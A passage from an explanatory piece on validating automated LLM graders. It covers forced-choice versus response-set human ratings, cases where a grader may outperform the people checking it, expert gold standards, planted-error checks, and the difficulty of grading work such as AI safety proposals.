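Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, compare this forced choice with "response sets," in which raters select every answer they consider reasonable. Leaving aside careless mistakes, the forced answers follow

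share choosing "toxic" = share accepting only "toxic" + share accepting both × how often those raters pick "toxic."

Suppose 20% of people accept only "toxic" as the label for a comment, 40% accept only "not toxic" and 40% accept both. If the last group picks "toxic" a quarter of the time, "toxic" gets 30% of the votes, and if it picks "toxic" three quarters of the time, "toxic" gets 50%. In both cases, 60% of people accept "toxic." A grader can therefore match people on which labels are acceptable and still appear to disagree with them, because it chooses differently when both labels are acceptable.

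Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, validation by forced choice sometimes selected a worse grader than validation using response sets. That grader performed at most 31% worse, measured by agreement with the response sets.

Response sets suit questions of interpretation better than questions of fact. If raters don't know whether two drugs interact, they may mark both answers as reasonable, even though only one is true. Before using response sets, a developer has to find out whether raters disagree because the question is ambiguous or because some of them don't know the answer.

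### Graders more accurate than the available people

Viewers' opinions are the standard for picture quality, so a video metric can at best predict a large panel's ratings more accurately than a small panel does. On factual questions, an automated grader may be right more often than anyone available to check it, and testing how well it agrees with people then becomes misleading.

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), a study of how language models work internally, used the Alternative Annotator Test to justify one of its graders. On 89% of items, the grader was at least as close to the other annotators as the person it replaced. The corresponding figure for people was 81%. These figures don't show that the grader was right more often than the graduate-student annotators.

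A perfect grader could do worse than a person on such a test. Suppose a misleading detail makes the usual human answer wrong on 10% of yes-or-no items, and each person also gives the other answer at random 5% of the time. Two people then agree on 90.5% of items, while a grader that is always right agrees with a person on only 86%.

*Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) points out that showing a model to be better than human annotators requires a gold standard, meaning labels more trustworthy than the model's or the annotators'. Developers can sometimes obtain one for a small sample by giving experts more time, sources and tools. The most informative items to check are those on which the grader and the original raters disagree. In the example with 20 factual errors, experts would need to check only 10 answers to find that the grader was right about all of them. The experts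 should not know which verdict came from the grader, and they should also check some items on which the grader and raters agreed, to find errors that both made.

Developers can also check an automated grader against errors they planted themselves. A developer who changes a correct dose to a dangerous one knows that the grader should mark the answer wrong, without asking a human panel. But a grader that catches planted errors may miss the subtler ones that AI systems make on their own.

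Questions with known answers have a similar limit, since success on them may not carry over to work that nobody can check. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) discusses the argument that a model might grade work it could not do, because comparing answers is easier than producing them, but maintains that weakness at a task can still make a model a less valid grader of it. Skill at a task doesn't guarantee good grading either. Several of the leading models for agent work were near chance at choosing between AI safety proposals. For such proposals, the best standard may be the results of the research. Those results would come too late to help anyone choose what to fund, but they could still show whether the grader had chosen well.
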